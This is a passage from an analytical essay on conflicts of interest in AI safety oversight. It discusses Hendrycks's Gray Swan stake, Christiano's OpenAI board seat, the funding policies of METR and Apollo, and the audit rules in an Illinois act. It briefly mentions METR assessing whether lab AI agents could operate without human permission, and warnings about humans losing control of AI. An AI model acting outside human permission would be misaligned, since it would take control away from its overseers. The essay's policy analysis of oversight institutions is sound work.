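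Opponents of the bill said Hendrycks was promoting a law that would create customers for his own company. He soon gave up his stake and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same to show that their motives were pure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The criticism was fair, because a company that sells safety tests could well gain from a law that requires testing. Hendrycks's stake gave him an interest in stricter rules, whereas most of the biologists with company ties were thought to have an interest in weaker ones. In Britain, Ian Hogarth had a similar interest to Hendrycks's through his holdings in safety tools, which he reportedly agreed to sell.

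There is little reason to think that the stake produced his opinions. In May 2023, more than a year before Gray Swan's launch, his centre organised a widely reported statement that AI could pose a risk of extinction, and he went on supporting the bill after he gave up the shares. Divestment therefore probably did not change his advice, but it did remove an argument that his opponents could use instead of discussing the bill. His challenge to the venture capitalists was reasonable, since they had large investments in companies the bill might have affected. However, their job is to own start-ups, and they could hardly sell them all to take part in a debate.

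### Paul Christiano's seat at OpenAI

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a non-profit research centre and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Collin Burns either ran briefly or was about to run. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's governing structure.

According to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, Paul Christiano is a full member of the Foundation's board and a non-voting observer on the company's. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his role slightly differently, reporting that he was joining both boards. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026)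 reported that the committee has the final say over releasing new models.

Christiano is keeping his post as a senior technical adviser to the government centre, but he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. Recusing himself from all evaluations is sensible, because a harsh report on a rival's model could help OpenAI almost as much as a favourable report on one of its own. But testing models is the centre's main work, so the government is giving up much of what he could do for it.

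The Foundation's announcement does not mention his pay or whether he still owns equity from his years at the company. Under section 208 he would have a conflict of interest even if he owned none, because the law also counts the financial interests of any organisation that a federal adviser serves as a director, and the Foundation owns a significant stake in OpenAI. The stake could also influence the safety committee. Its members may have to decide whether to delay a model when the delay would reduce the Foundation's wealth and what it can give to charity, and even a director who owns no shares can feel responsible for protecting a charity's assets.

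The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and another co-founder of Gray Swan. If he still owns part of the company, he has some financial interest in labs paying for more safety testing, which may conflict with the Foundation's interest in OpenAI's share price.

Christiano warned when he joined that rapid development could soon create a real risk of people permanently losing control of AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Like Ananda Chakrabarty's warnings, this went against the commercial interest of his own organisation, which makes it more credible. His committee votes on particular models would be more informative, but it is unclear whether the public will ever learn them.

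### METR, Apollo and their conflict policies

Governments and labs increasingly rely on outside organisations to test models. Two of the best known, METR and Apollo Research, have nearly opposite policies on payment.

METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free access to their models. It cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier labs. It tries to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The rule on donations used to be looser. In an earlier post, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

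The stricter rule will matter more once Anthropic goes public. Its staff may then have billions of dollars to give away, and many of them care about AI safety. An evaluator that depended on their gifts would have a financial interest in Anthropic's share price even if it owned no shares. Refusing the money could make it harder for METR to hire, though. Barnes wrote in the same post that fundraising partly limited METR's hiring and that it had to compete with the labs for staff.

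Apollo Research asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this on the grounds that evaluation should become a normal profession in which people earn a living. Apollo does not accept payment that depends on the result, or grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and it recuses staff who have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a kind of company that can have shareholders. Its policy rules out investment from the labs it tests, but some venture capital funds that might want to invest in Apollo also own shares in labs.

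| | METR | Apollo Research | Auditors under the Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from labs | None, but free use of models | Market price, whatever the result | Allowed, whatever the result |
| Ownership ties between the organisation and a lab | No funding from AI companies | No investments from labs it evaluates | Forbidden in either direction |
| Staff with a financial interest in a lab | Mitigates the conflict where possible and discloses the rest | Recusal from that evaluation | The audit report must list any conflicts |

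Apollo's rule on staff is clearer, but METR's refusal of fees probably gives it more independence, because a company that pays for evaluations can hire someone more lenient next time. Neither policy removes the need for the labs' cooperation. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human permission. It was unusually frank about its own position. Its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it said that this had influenced how it designed the exercise and some of its smaller judgments:

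- Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

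The companies could not veto the final report, and METR, which considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, stood by its conclusions. But the report shows that an evaluator that takes no fees, and no donations from lab staff, can still have a reason to go easy on a company, because it depends on the company for access. Selling shares would not change this. Only a rule requiring labs to give evaluators access would remove the problem.

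Funders can have conflicts too, because a foundation's staff can decide which evaluators survive, and some of those staff may have friends or investments at the labs. Open Philanthropy requires staff who investigate grants to list relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict, and to update the list every year. The foundation can then act on conflicts internally, much as a university does under the federal disclosure rule.

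Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that labs pay into a common fund for evaluations, which would make each evaluator less dependent on any single lab. However, the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry association, would start the fund. Rival labs may well all prefer lenient evaluators, so someone outside the industry should choose who gets the money.

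### The Illinois audit rule

From January 2028, Illinois's act requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party every year to audit whether they are following the act, including its requirement that they comply with their own published safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that neither California nor New York requires this. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that those states' laws only require labs to describe how they use outside assessors.

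The act bars a lab from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party", and it forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. In its report, the auditor must name the people who worked on the audit, list any conflicts of interest they have, and describe how it manages such conflicts. The lab must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

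The ban applies to the auditing organisation, and on a plain reading it does not stop individual auditors from owning shares in the lab. Someone who left OpenAI with $500,000 of vested equity could apparently help to audit it, provided the report disclosed the interest. Apollo's policy is stricter and would keep that person out. The act may also be too strict, because it sets no minimum for a financial interest. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, an auditing firm might own a few through an index fund, and it is unclear whether that would disqualify the firm.

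The lab also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason not to be too harsh. The act could have let the state choose the auditor. A lab that fails to get a proper audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine.

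It may be hard to find enough skilled auditors with no ties to the labs. The act requires experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, and many of those experts used to work at a lab. METR never intended to present itself as an auditor, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. The people who know most about auditing may also want to sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of the labs, and Charlotte Stix, a co-author, works at Apollo, which charges for evaluations. Her conflict is a mild version of Hendrycks's, and readers can allow for it because her employer is well known.

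### Shares that outsiders cannot see

Finding out what shares researchers hold is harder than finding out who employs them. Krimsky counted biologists' company ties largely from the public documents of listed firms, but a prospectus normally gives the holdings of directors, top executives and the largest shareholders, not those of ordinary researchers. The Illinois act also requires labs to file a list of owners with the state. A private company must list anyone who owns at least 5% of it, and a listed company only those who own at least 50%. Amodei's stake of about 2% would not appear on either list, although it could be worth billions of dollars.

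Disclosing shares matters most for researchers who have left a lab. When a safety paper lists Anthropic as an affiliation, readers can take that into account. If a researcher moved to a university or a non-profit three years ago and kept $3 million of vested shares, the new affiliation will make the work look independent.
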